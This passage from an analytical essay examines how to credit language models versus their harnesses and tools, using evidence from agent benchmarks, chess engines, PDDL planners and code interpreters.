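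Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, reached the opposite conclusion after testing five models with five harnesses on 107 medical tasks. The model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, and particular model-harness pairings for another 12%. The rest was variation between repeated runs. On tasks that required finding facts in long patient histories, changing the harness produced 0.64 times as much variance as changing the model. Leaving out two of the five models, with the same harnesses and tasks, raised that ratio to 1.45, so the harness then accounted for more variance than the model.

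Whether the model or the harness matters more depends on which models and harnesses are compared. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that across many benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. This ratio is useful for describing the systems people currently use, but it would shrink if a much worse harness were added to the comparison.

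A tool's contribution also depends on the model using it. Wang and colleagues also ran removal tests in a simple harness of their own. Removing the planning tool lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on browser tasks by 18 points, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did equally well with or without it. An engineer who had tested only Qwen might have removed the tool.

A good baseline should also rule out simpler explanations for a gain, such as extra text or extra computation. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, gave customer-service agents either a plan written for the task or, as a placebo, shuffled words of the same length. The real plan raised the success rate by 7.2 points more than the shuffled text did, with a 90% interval of about 1 to 13 points, so extra text alone doesn't explain the gain. Extra computation might explain gains in other studies. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic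 Agents* (2026), a harness that made an agent stop and report difficulties also used more computation in every comparison. An experimenter would have to give the plain agent the same computation budget before crediting the harness's design.

Even with a good baseline, the credit a tool gets depends on what *v* measures. Zhang, Xu and Chen also tested a verifier that checked finished work. It could not raise the success rate, because it ran after the task was over, so it would have received no credit in a removal test that measured success. But with the verifier, the system accepted a wrong result in 21% of runs, down from 57%. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the harness explained only 0.3% of the variation in whether agents solved coding tasks, but the model Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another.

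### Measuring a tool in training compute

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test may not be as impressive as a ten-point gain on a history test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Compute here means the amount of calculation used to train a model. Researchers measure how well a model trained on compute *C* performs with the tool, then estimate *C′*, the compute needed to train a model that performs equally well without it. The gain is *C′*/*C*, so a gain of 5 means that the tool helped as much as training with five times the compute.

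Their example of tool use was Toolformer, a small language model trained to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. That put the gain above 20, and the extra training used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. On translation, the gain was 1, meaning no improvement, even though Toolformer could call a translation system.

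When no model of the right size exists for comparison, Davidson and colleagues sometimes assume that scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute. In one case, 200 times more compute raised a mathematics score by 20 points, and a better method of checking answers raised it by 8 points. Under this assumption, the checking method improved the score as much as using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times more compute would have.

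The unit is intuitive, but it can overstate a tool's contribution. If extra training barely improves performance on some task, even a modest tool will have a very large compute-equivalent gain. If no language model can do the task without the tool, *C′* doesn't exist and the gain is undefined. Davidson and colleagues give synthesizing chemicals as an example, since a model of any size needs laboratory equipment to do it. The gain can also change with scale, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which applies the measure to training methods, treats it as a function of compute instead of a single number. A gain of 20 for a small model of Toolformer's era may be a poor guide to the gain a current model would get from the same calculator.

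### How many other tasks does the part serve?

Davidson and colleagues also warn that a tool that improves a model's score on one benchmark as much as five times the training compute would may be less useful overall than the extra compute. A calculator helps with arithmetic, whereas more training tends to help with many kinds of task. None of the scores above reflects this difference, because each covers only the tasks its testers chose.

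Suppose the scheduling system also receives 100 letters to translate, and the model translates 80 of them well with or without the solver. The model gets credit for all 80, and the solver gets none. Since Shapley values add across sets of tasks, the totals become 135 for the model and 35 for the solver. Adding a few more kinds of office work that don't need the solver would make its share of the credit very small, even though the system would still do far worse at scheduling without it.

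An evaluator could just as easily choose tasks that favour the solver, which can also plan delivery routes and assign exam rooms without being rewritten. But somebody has to write the constraints for each new problem. If an engineer writes them, each use requires new work. If the language model writes them, the solver's breadth comes partly from the model. It therefore makes sense to report, alongside a component's score, how many other tasks it could serve without new code, training or instructions from people. That number may matter more than the score in the dispute between the services picture and the general-agent picture, because a component that adds a little to thousands of unrelated tasks is evidence of generality even if a specialist beats it on each one.

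### Who chose the steps?

A language model can also get credit for decisions that an engineer made. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes workflows, in which software sets the order of steps in advance, from agents, in which the language model decides what to do next. A benchmark score usually doesn't show which kind of system produced it.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found an extreme case in a benchmark they audited. The task was to download pages of trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit the result. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The harness retried failed downloads, worked through the pages, removed the duplicates and submitted the records, so the model had very little to decide.

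The scoring was also faulty because it checked only the form of a submission, so invented records scored the same as correct ones. When the researchers let the models make the decisions and compared the submissions with the true records, eight models scored between zero and 0.974 out of 1, with Claude Fable 5 the highest. Correcting the scoring alone would not have revealed these differences, because the models submitted identical records with the original harness. Some of the lowest scores may reflect trouble copying out a long list rather than bad decisions.

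One proposed condition for crediting the model is that the harness must leave it every decision that a benchmark is said to measure. Otherwise, the benchmark's designers should either hand those decisions to the model or attribute the score to the whole system. In LLM+P, for example, a fixed script calls a language model and then a planner. By this standard, a high score for LLM+P could show that the model translates planning problems well, but not that it knows when a problem needs a planner.

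Engineers may not need to choose steps for the next model that they chose for an earlier one. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) examines whether a model can absorb the benefits of a harness and then work without it. Models of the same size as the originals performed worse than the originals did with the harness, but larger models and models that reasoned for longer could narrow or close the gap.

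## What does a language model add to a chess engine or a planner?

Chess is a convenient place to run a removal test, because playing strength comes down to one number. The Elo system gives every player a rating, and only the differences between ratings matter. Counting a draw as half a win, player A's expected score against player B is

1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

A 200-point rating lead implies an expected score of 76%, and a 600-point lead implies 97%. But a rating depends on the opponents a player has faced, and the notes to the *LLM Chess Leaderboard* warn against comparing ratings from different pools of players.

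### Chess without an engine

In 2024, according to those notes, most chat models could barely compete with a program that picked legal moves at random. Some lost by attempting illegal moves, and others shuffled pieces until the game reached its 200-move limit. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) ranked more than 50 models and put the best, OpenAI's o3, at about 758 Elo, which is a beginner's rating.

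Progress since then has been fast. Kaggle, a data-science platform owned by Google, runs a public contest, Game Arena. For the contest's first chess ranking, Chessdom reports, models received only text input, had no tools or software to catch illegal moves, and played at least 40 games against each opponent. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports that by early 2026 Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the ranking, well ahead of the previous Gemini generation.

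Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) make the most useful comparison with engines in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. They rated general models, engines and their own chess model, Queen, on a single scale tied to Lichess chess ratings. They also limited how many positions the engine Stockfish could examine before each move.

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, 3,000 positions per move | 2838 |
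| Median grandmaster on Lichess | 2730 |
| Queen | 2697 |
| Stockfish, 1,000 positions per move | 2597 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| Stockfish, 100 positions per move | 2085 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| Stockfish, 10 positions per move | 1978 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning at length before each move, played about as well as Stockfish does after evaluating 100 positions, which takes an ordinary computer well under a thousandth of a second. Gemini 3.1 Pro's expected score against Stockfish limited to 3,000 positions would be 2.5%.

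A game with GPT-5.6 Sol often cost more than $15, so each model played only 32 games. With so few games, the 130-point gap between Gemini and Sol could be luck. Language models did worse in other tests. In April, a leaderboard tracked by Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest* rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1869. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 models and found that none could beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateur players. The choice of models probably explains much of *ChessArena*'s weaker result, since language models improved so much at chess within a year.

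Models have improved at chess puzzles too. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) consists of 100 new positions, each with a single best move. No model reached 40% when the benchmark came out in December 2025, but by July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 64%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Epoch AI also gave five human players a somewhat harder sample of 20 puzzles. The best two, rated 2400 and 2035, each got 75%, and a third, rated 2265, got 50%. The best general models are therefore about as good at these puzzles as strong club players, and perhaps better.

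Full-strength Stockfish is far stronger than all of them, although nobody has rated it on the same scale. Banks, in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (18th July)*, rates Stockfish 18 at 3827 in a variant of chess with shuffled starting positions. That rating comes from games against other engines, so the difference between it and Gemini's 2201 is meaningless. Stockfish's developers have since released version 19, which gained up to 44 points over version 18 in their tests.

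### Passing on the engine's move

A chatbot that sends the position to Stockfish and repeats the reply plays exactly as well as Stockfish. If the engine scores 99% against some opponent, so does the pair, and removing the language model changes nothing. Removing the engine lowers the score to what the model can get alone, perhaps 2.5%. The Shapley values are then 1.25 points for the model and 97.75 for the engine. The model's 1.25 points reflect how it would have played alone, since it contributed nothing to the moves the pair made.

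A language model lets a beginner ask in ordinary words why a knight retreat was a mistake, whereas Stockfish returns a score and a sequence of moves. Removing the model might greatly lower scores on a test of how much the beginner learns. But the model is explaining a choice that the engine made, and a model rated 2100 may not be able to identify why a much stronger engine ranked one quiet move above another.

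The model could also overrule the engine, but that would make the pair stronger only if the model could identify the engine's mistakes. For example, if a bad override loses five times as much as a good one gains, more than five in six overrides must be right for the pair to benefit. A much weaker player will rarely manage that against a modern engine, so its safest policy is to copy every engine move.

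### When people played alongside engines

Chess players tried this kind of partnership long before language models. In 1998, the year after he lost to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both had a computer at the board. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. He said the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

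In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament allowed any mixture of people and computers. Two American amateurs with three computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov concluded that a good process for working with the machines mattered more than chess strength. The engines played better than the amateurs, but the amateurs contributed by knowing which positions to investigate further and which engine to consult.

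That contribution did not last. The economist Tyler Cowen still argued in *Average Is Over* (2013) that good human-engine teams beat engines playing alone, but few people would defend that now. The decline is hard to date more precisely than the 2010s because freestyle tournaments were small, the entrants used different hardware, and a "team" might have let its engine choose every move. Correspondence chess, where players can consult engines for days, offers little help either, because nearly all games between its top players now end in draws, which leaves little room for a person's ideas to affect the result.

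The history suggests that a weaker partner can help an engine for a while, as long as it makes different mistakes and intervenes at the right times. It also suggests that a single measurement of a hybrid can become outdated. A removal test in 2005 would have shown that the human added real playing strength, but the same test fifteen years later would have shown almost no contribution, even if the human had not changed.

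### Moving the engine's knowledge into a network

Some systems use a neural network trained on a chess engine's evaluations, so they don't need the engine during play. Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind built one in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They used the engine Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which produced about 15 billion examples. They then trained a 270-million-parameter transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict those estimates. The transformer scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without looking further ahead.

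The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess but only 2299 against other programs. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) later estimated its rating at 2682. These ratings differ by almost 600 points for the same network, so a single rating means little on its own. The same paper also describes a Llama language model trained on chess, with an estimated rating of 2630, so a network designed for text can also learn to play chess well.

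For these systems, the result of a removal test depends on when the experimenter removes the engine. Removing Stockfish during play doesn't affect Ruoss's network, but removing it before training would have left the network with no move evaluations to learn from. One engine can also depend on another. Stockfish 19's network learned from hundreds of billions of positions that its developers had scored with a network from Leela Chess Zero, a rival open-source engine.

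In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), Schultz and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, trained a language model on text describing chess and several other board games. The model could propose moves, predict the resulting position and estimate who was winning. They then added two kinds of search. In external search, a conventional program explored a tree of moves and called the model at each step. In internal search, the model wrote out a tree of possibilities as text and then chose a move. Both made the model considerably stronger, and the system reached grandmaster level while examining far fewer positions than a conventional engine.

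External search is Symbolic[Neuro] in Kautz's notation. Internal search has no outer program, because the model learned to carry out a specialist's procedure itself. This is some evidence for the general-agent picture, in which one network can take over a tool's job. However, Schultz and colleagues had to train the model specifically on board games, so the model is also what Drexler meant by a service.

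### Queen

Queen, the chess model in the ratings table, builds the specialist into the language model. The specialist is a network from Leela Chess Zero with 240 million parameters, which processes the position. The language model is SmolLM3-3B, a small general model with little or no chess training. New connecting layers let it use Leela's internal representation of the board as it generates text.

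Bhaskar and colleagues first froze both halves of the combined model and trained only the connection between them, along with new vocabulary for pieces and squares. The combined model answered questions such as which pieces stand on the g-file, and later what would attack a given square after several more moves. The researchers then trained it to imitate several thousand sample explanations from GPT-5.6 Sol.

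In each round of the next stage, the model suggested three moves in a position and explained each resulting position. Another language model then merged the three explanations into one explanation of the original position. Stockfish filtered out mistakes at several points. Training on the surviving explanations taught the model to produce the better analysis directly. After seven rounds, its rating had risen from 1782 to 2697.

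To test the system without the Leela network, Bhaskar and colleagues replaced the network with a written list of the pieces and their squares. The rating fell from 1782 to 514, the same rating they give a model that lost all 32 of its games. The share of tactical puzzles on which the system's first move was not a mistake fell from 73.9% to 9.7%. They ran this test before the seven rounds of improvement, because repeating those rounds without Leela would have been expensive. A version without Leela might have learned to play reasonably well by the end of them. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) wrongly presents this as a test of the finished model.

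Another reason not to give Leela all the credit is that the language model couldn't use the Leela network's chess knowledge without training on board questions. When Bhaskar and colleagues kept the network but skipped that training, the rating also fell to 514. Removing either the network or the training ruins the system's play, so crediting each with the full drop would count much of the same gain twice. Shapley values are meant to correct this double counting.

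However, putting Leela's chess knowledge into words made the play worse. Novaknown reports that Bhaskar and colleagues rate the Leela network alone at 2987, which is 290 points above Queen. Queen's expected score against its own chess component would therefore be about 16%. On 1,000 positions with at least five good moves each, Queen chose a different move from Leela 54% of the time. This suggests some independence, but disagreeing with a stronger player does not usually improve play.

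Queen's contribution is explanation, and its results there are mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol, a large general model, scored its own explanations and Queen's from 1 to 5. Both got 3.51 for discussing sensible alternatives, but Queen got only 2.76 to Sol's 3.61 for correctly using chess ideas such as forks and pins. Sol may have favoured its own writing. Still, Queen finds better moves than Sol, and it is plausible that it explains them less well.

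Queen has about 4 billion parameters, roughly a thousandth of the number Bhaskar and colleagues attribute to the frontier models it beat. On the first of the four tests, whether trained specialists keep their lead, this result supports the services picture, but only a little, because a general agent can call Stockfish. The rapid improvement of general models is slight evidence against that picture. They went from losing to random moves to beating most club players, while also improving at many other things, although their developers haven't disclosed how much chess they put into the training.

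### From a sentence to a plan

In chess, the position is already in a form that the engine can read. In planning, somebody has to describe the problem first, and this gives a language model more to do. Take a simple delivery request: "The parcel and the truck are both in Stockholm. Get the parcel to London." PDDL, the planners' standard language, divides the description into two files. The domain file lists the possible actions. Three are enough here, shown with their conditions and effects in simplified form:

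| Action | Possible when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| load the parcel | parcel and truck are in the same city | parcel is in the truck |
| drive from one city to another | truck is in the first city | truck is in the second city |
| unload the parcel | parcel is in the truck | parcel is in the truck's city |

The task file describes the particular request, and the language model can write it:

```
(:objects parcel1 - parcel  truck1 - truck
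          stockholm london - city)
(:init (at parcel1 stockholm) (at truck1 stockholm))
(:goal (at parcel1 london))
```

The planner now searches. The truck can start by driving away or loading the parcel. Driving away first doesn't help because it leaves the parcel behind, so the planner eventually finds the three-step plan: load in Stockholm, drive to London, unload. With 40 trucks and 200 parcels, the language model's job would be longer but no harder, while the planner's could become enormously harder.

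A small mistake in the translation would make the plan useless. If the model wrote `(at truck1 london)` as the goal, the planner would return a one-step plan, "drive to London", that leaves the parcel in Stockholm.

This is how LLM+P works, except that its designers also show the language model an example of a correct translation and supply the domain file themselves. In 2023 they reported that the combination found optimal plans for most of their robot-planning problems, whereas the language model alone usually failed to produce even a workable one. Whoever wrote the domain file deserves part of the credit, because that file contains the rules of the world. That contribution may be shrinking, since *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tested 20 models and found that some could write missing actions for a domain file and help turn ordinary instructions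 into task files.

Logic-LM does the same for reasoning puzzles. Given "All birds lay eggs. Tweety is a bird. Does Tweety lay eggs?", the language model writes a rule, a fact and a query:

- Bird(x) → LaysEggs(x)
- Bird(Tweety)
- LaysEggs(Tweety)?

In Logic-LM, which Pan and colleagues built in 2023, a language model translates a problem into logical formulas and a solver derives the answer. If the solver can't parse the formulas, its error message goes back to the language model, which tries again. They reported an average improvement of 39.2% over asking the same model for the answer directly, and 18.4% over having it reason step by step first. The second figure is the better measure of the solver's contribution, because step-by-step reasoning was already available without a solver. The drop between the two figures also shows that part of the solver's apparent value can disappear when the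 model reasons for longer.

### Kambhampati's case for external checkers

In a 2024 position paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, of Arizona State University, and his colleagues argued for a different division of labour, in which the language model proposes plans and separate programs check them. They argued that a language model predicts likely text and has no procedure for guaranteeing that step 40 of a plan is still possible after the first 39. In tests they cited, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans could be carried out and reached the goal. They argued that asking the model to check its own work doesn't solve this, because checking a plan requires the same kind of reasoning as making one.

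However, language models contain a lot of knowledge about the world and easily produce plausible ideas. In the proposed framework, a language model writes a candidate plan and a set of "critics" examines it. Some critics are sound, meaning that they never accept an invalid plan. One of these is VAL, a program that checks each action in a PDDL plan in turn to confirm that it is possible. Other critics, which can be language models, judge style or preference. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the loop continues until every critic accepts the plan or time runs out.

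With VAL's feedback, GPT-4 solved 82% of tasks within 15 rounds in Blocksworld, a classic problem about restacking blocks, and 70% of a set of delivery problems. But when the experimenters replaced the words in Blocksworld with unrelated ones, GPT-4 solved only about 10%, because it rarely proposed a plausible plan for VAL to accept.

Some of this gain would come from repeated guessing. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of being correct, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 12% and *k* = 15, that is 85%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands a problem tends to do so every time. But Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati found in 2024 that asking the model again until a sound checker accepted its answer kept most of the benefit of more elaborate feedback. The checker helped mainly by recognising correct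 plans.

Kambhampati makes two independent claims. The first is that language models can't produce long, correct plans by themselves, which is largely outdated because later models are better at planning. The second is that only a sound checker can guarantee that a plan is correct. This doesn't depend on how good the models get, because even a model that is right 99% of the time doesn't indicate which of its answers are wrong.

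### GPT-5 against a planner

In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) compared language models with LAMA, a strong planner. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the answers. Some tasks were very large, with up to 477 blocks to rearrange. Each language model received the PDDL files, a list of common errors and two solved examples from other domains. It had one attempt and no tools. LAMA had 30 minutes per task on a single processor core and stopped at the first plan it found. The researchers used VAL to check all the language models' plans.

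GPT-5 solved 205 tasks, LAMA 204, DeepSeek R1 157 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 155. Some valid plans had more than 500 steps. Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every name in the files with a random string, which makes no difference to a planner but removes clues, such as "truck" and "drive", that a language model could use.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names |
|---|---|---|---|
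| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 28 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack: serve sandwiches to children with allergies | 18 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile: paint a floor in a pattern | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic: run an elevator | 45 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers: coordinate planetary rovers | 34 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban: push boxes onto targets | 21 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner: collect tools and tighten nuts | 15 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport: deliver packages | 33 | 27 | 21 |
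| Total | 204 | 205 | 152 |

GPT-5 and LAMA tied overall, but their results differed widely by domain. GPT-5 was far ahead in Childsnack and Spanner, while in the other six domains together it solved 122 tasks to LAMA's 171. Spanner suggests why. The agent walks down a one-way corridor to a gate, and each spanner works only once. A person soon sees that the solution is to pick up every spanner on the way. LAMA measures its progress using a simplified version of the problem in which spanners don't wear out, so one spanner is enough in that version. It therefore passes the others, reaches the gate with too few, and can't go back. GPT-5 may have found the simple strategy and written it out as a long plan. Simple strategies help less in Sokoban, where pushing one box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

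GPT-5 solved 53 fewer tasks when the names were randomized, so it had relied partly on what the words meant. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 9 fewer, though it had to reason for much longer. These drops matter for claims about abstract reasoning, but less in practice, since real planning problems have meaningful names.

Because the two systems were good at different things, a hybrid would have beaten both. It would have solved at least 257 tasks, counting the better system's score in each domain plus three Floortile tasks that GPT-5 solved and LAMA didn't. The hybrid could run both systems and use VAL to discard invalid plans, so it wouldn't need to judge which system to trust. If 257 is the joint score, the Shapley values are 129 for GPT-5 and 128 for LAMA.

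In a 2026 revision, retitled *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa and colleagues added newer models and stronger planners. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, compared with 234 for the best planner and 155 for the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro. Changing only the general model therefore increased the number of tasks solved by 90, without a new tool or domain file.

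This is better evidence for the general-agent picture than anything in chess. A model that also writes essays and computer code now solves more of these tasks than the best planning software, which comes from decades of specialized research. The lead is small and covers only eight of the many domains that planning researchers use. But specialist software was until recently clearly ahead, as it was of the models that Kambhampati criticized, and the general-agent picture predicts that such leads will disappear.

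LAMA is far cheaper to run because it needs only one processor core and 8 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the 2025 models whose size is public, needs an estimated 1,000 gigabytes or more of memory on specialized chips. The whole GPT-5 experiment cost about $100, so the cost of a single plan would matter to few companies. It would matter to a delivery firm that replans its routes every minute, and the firm might keep the planner for that reason, which both pictures allow.

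### Why chess and planning differ

In these tests, any plan that worked was good enough, but a chess move has to withstand a strong opponent's replies. Once GPT-5 has found a method for collecting spanners, a longer corridor makes the plan longer but requires no new idea. A chess player who knows every general principle still meets positions where following them leads to the wrong move, and can only discover this by calculating. Stockfish can examine millions of positions in the time a language model takes to write a sentence about one.

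The specialists also differ in how specialized they are. Chess has had the same rules for centuries, and Stockfish's developers have tuned every part of it to those rules. LAMA has to accept any problem written in PDDL, including ones its designers never imagined, so it can't rely on methods that work only for Spanner. A program written only for Spanner would solve all 45 tasks almost instantly, and no language model could beat it. General models may therefore catch up with the broader tools first, and with programs built for one fixed task last, if at all.

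Corrêa and colleagues' comparison also left out the job that LLM+P gives to the language model, which is to write the problem in PDDL. Both sides received finished PDDL files, which hardly anyone outside research has. A warehouse manager, for example, has a spreadsheet, some habits and a few unwritten rules, and a planner can't use these until someone formalizes them. A language model could formalize them for a planner, plan directly from the manager's description, or write its own search program. A fair comparison of these options would start from the manager's description and check each plan against what the manager wanted, which VAL cannot do.

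## Is a code interpreter a specialist tool at all?

Stockfish contains a lot of chess knowledge, and LAMA contains methods that planning researchers refined over decades. A Python interpreter contains nothing about either subject. It can play chess or schedule deliveries only after somebody writes a program for the job, and in a hybrid system the language model usually writes it. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024), a survey of tools for language models, covers both using tools and making them, and a model with an interpreter often does both in a single answer.

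That makes the interpreter the hardest component to score. Removing it may lower a system's results a lot, but the model wrote the program that produced them. The interpreter would be useless to a model that couldn't program. The Shapley value would still give the interpreter half the credit for every problem that needed both.

Interpreters also usually come with libraries of ready-made programs. Python installations, for example, often include libraries for linear algebra, statistics or image processing. A model can solve a thousand simultaneous equations with one line that calls such a library. It is then using a specialist tool that other people wrote, and the interpreter only gives access to it. A fair score would separate the code the model wrote from the library code it called, but benchmark results almost never do this.

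### The same problem in text and in code

How many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or 5 but not by 7? A model without tools can count in groups. There are 333 multiples of 3 and 200 multiples of 5, but 66 numbers are multiples of both, so 333 + 200 − 66 = 467 are divisible by at least one. The same method, applied to multiples of 21, 35 and 105, shows that 47 + 28 − 9 = 66 of those are also divisible by 7, which leaves 467 − 66 = 401.

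A model with an interpreter can write this instead:

```
print(sum(1 for n in range(1, 1001)
          if (n % 3 == 0 or n % 5 == 0) and n % 7 != 0))
```

Here `n % 3` means the remainder after dividing by 3. The program checks every number in turn and prints 401. The model needed no insight about overlapping groups, but it had to restate the question exactly. If it had written `and` instead of `or`, the program would have printed 57.

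Now suppose the digits of each number must also add up to a prime. The program needs only one more condition, but the grouping method no longer works. A model without tools might have to check hundreds of numbers in writing, and it could make a mistake on any of them.

In 2022, Luyu Gao and colleagues built a system called PAL ("program-aided language models"). Codex, an OpenAI model, wrote a short Python program for each school word problem, and the interpreter ran it to get the answer. PAL scored 72.0% on a standard set of problems, compared with 65.6% when Codex reasoned in text. When the researchers put much larger numbers into the same problems, the score for reasoning in text fell to 23.1%, while PAL scored 61.2%. Larger numbers don't change the reasoning a word problem needs, so most of the interpreter's value here came from reliable arithmetic.

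### Lin and Xu's proof

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, set out to prove that a tool can extend what a model can do. They started from an earlier theorem about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. According to the theorem, this training can only change the odds among solutions the model could already write, so a solution with zero probability before training still has zero probability afterwards.

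Let *q*(*y*) be the probability that a text-only model writes a particular complete solution *y*, and let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the same model writes it when it has a tool. Lin and Xu call the set of solutions with probability at least ε the model's empirical support, or supp_ε. Their theorem says that for some threshold ε and some family of problems,

supp_ε(*q*) ⊂ supp_ε(*p*)

In words, the model with the tool can produce every solution that the text-only model can, and at least one more.

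The proof has two parts. First, the model with the tool can ignore it, so it can still write any text-only solution. Second, a problem's solution can contain a random string of *m* ones and zeros that only the tool can look up. The text-only model has to guess the string, so *q*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) × 2^−*m*. With 20 digits, its chance of guessing correctly is about one in a million. A threshold between the two probabilities then puts the solution inside the set for the model with the tool and outside the set for the text-only model.

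The argument assumes that both systems use the same language model, that the tool always returns the same output for the same input, and that the model can't work out that output itself. The last assumption doesn't fit a Python interpreter, because a model given enough steps could work through any program line by line in writing.

The first part also has a gap, because it shows only that the model with the tool gives each text-only solution some probability, while the theorem requires that probability to stay above ε. Suppose ε is 1% and the text-only model writes a certain solution 1.5% of the time. If the model with the tool writes code in half its attempts, that solution could fall to 0.75% and drop out of the set.

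Lin and Xu's second theorem, which considers a model with a limited number of tokens, fits Python better. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, whereas a model reasoning in text would have to write out every check. Whenever the steps of a method take more tokens to write out as the problem grows, there is some problem size at which the steps exceed the limit but a program that carries them out still fits.

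This is a convincing account of why interpreters help, but it compares two versions of the same method. Nobody could check ten million numbers in writing, but the grouping method answers the original counting question for ten million (4,000,001) in the same few lines. A text-only model therefore needs an interpreter only when it has no shortcut. The limit also leaves out running time, so a short program counts as feasible even if it would take longer than the age of the universe to run.

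Lin and Xu also ran an experiment in which they used 10,000 mathematics problems to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to use Python. They then gave this model and a text-only model up to 256 attempts at each of 512 very hard competition problems. The model with Python solved about 79 problems (15.4% of the 512) that the text-only model never solved, and the text-only model solved about 9 (1.8%) that the model with Python never did. Lin and Xu label the text-only model simply as Qwen3-8B, so it may not have had the extra training, and some of the gain may come from that training rather than from Python.

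Python helped even on the problems that looked least suited to it. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how far a standard algorithm could solve each problem. On the lowest-rated problems, the model they tested still scored about 9 points higher with Python than without it. In some solutions, it used short programs to test a guess before attempting a proof. Rewarding the model for writing code earlier increased its code runs on a competition exam from 1.3 to 3.3 per problem, but accuracy did not clearly change.

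### Is the gain from tools shrinking?

OpenAI's April 2025 results on the 2025 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, were among the best-known scores for models with access to Python. An interpreter suits this exam unusually well because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and many of the problems ask for a count or a sum that a short program can find by trying every case.

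The table compares those scores with PAL's and with results from 2026. The last column gives the share of the model's failures that disappeared when it had tools.

| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | Codex (PAL) | 65.6% | 72.0% | 19% |
| The same, with large numbers | Codex (PAL) | 23.1% | 61.2% | 50% |
| AIME 2025 | o3 | 88.9% | 98.4% | 86% |
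| AIME 2025 | o4-mini | 92.7% | 99.5% | 93% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 18% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 13% |
| ArXivMath | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 91.3% | 93.9% | 29% |
| Chartography | Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% | 76% |
| Chartography | Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% | 75% |
| Chartography | Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% | 76% |

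In research mathematics, a strong model now gains little from tools. The ArXivMath benchmark takes questions with definite answers from recent papers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports results from four attempts at each of 49 problems. The percentages correspond to 179 correct answers out of 196 without tools and 184 with them. Some of the papers may have been in the training data, which would inflate the unaided score.

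Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert questions in dozens of subjects. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of notes on the test, gives the scores for Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, and the June *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 gives the scores for that model. The gain from tools fell from 7.9 points to 5.5 between the two models because the score without tools rose while the score with tools did not change. The score with tools was still 65.0% for Fable 5.1 in September, according to the AI software company Vellum.

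These scores are weak evidence about the interpreter, though, because the tools on this test include web search and many of the questions depend on obscure facts. Vellum also reports that GPT-6 Astra got 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but only 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. Neither searching nor programming will help a model if a question's official answer is wrong.

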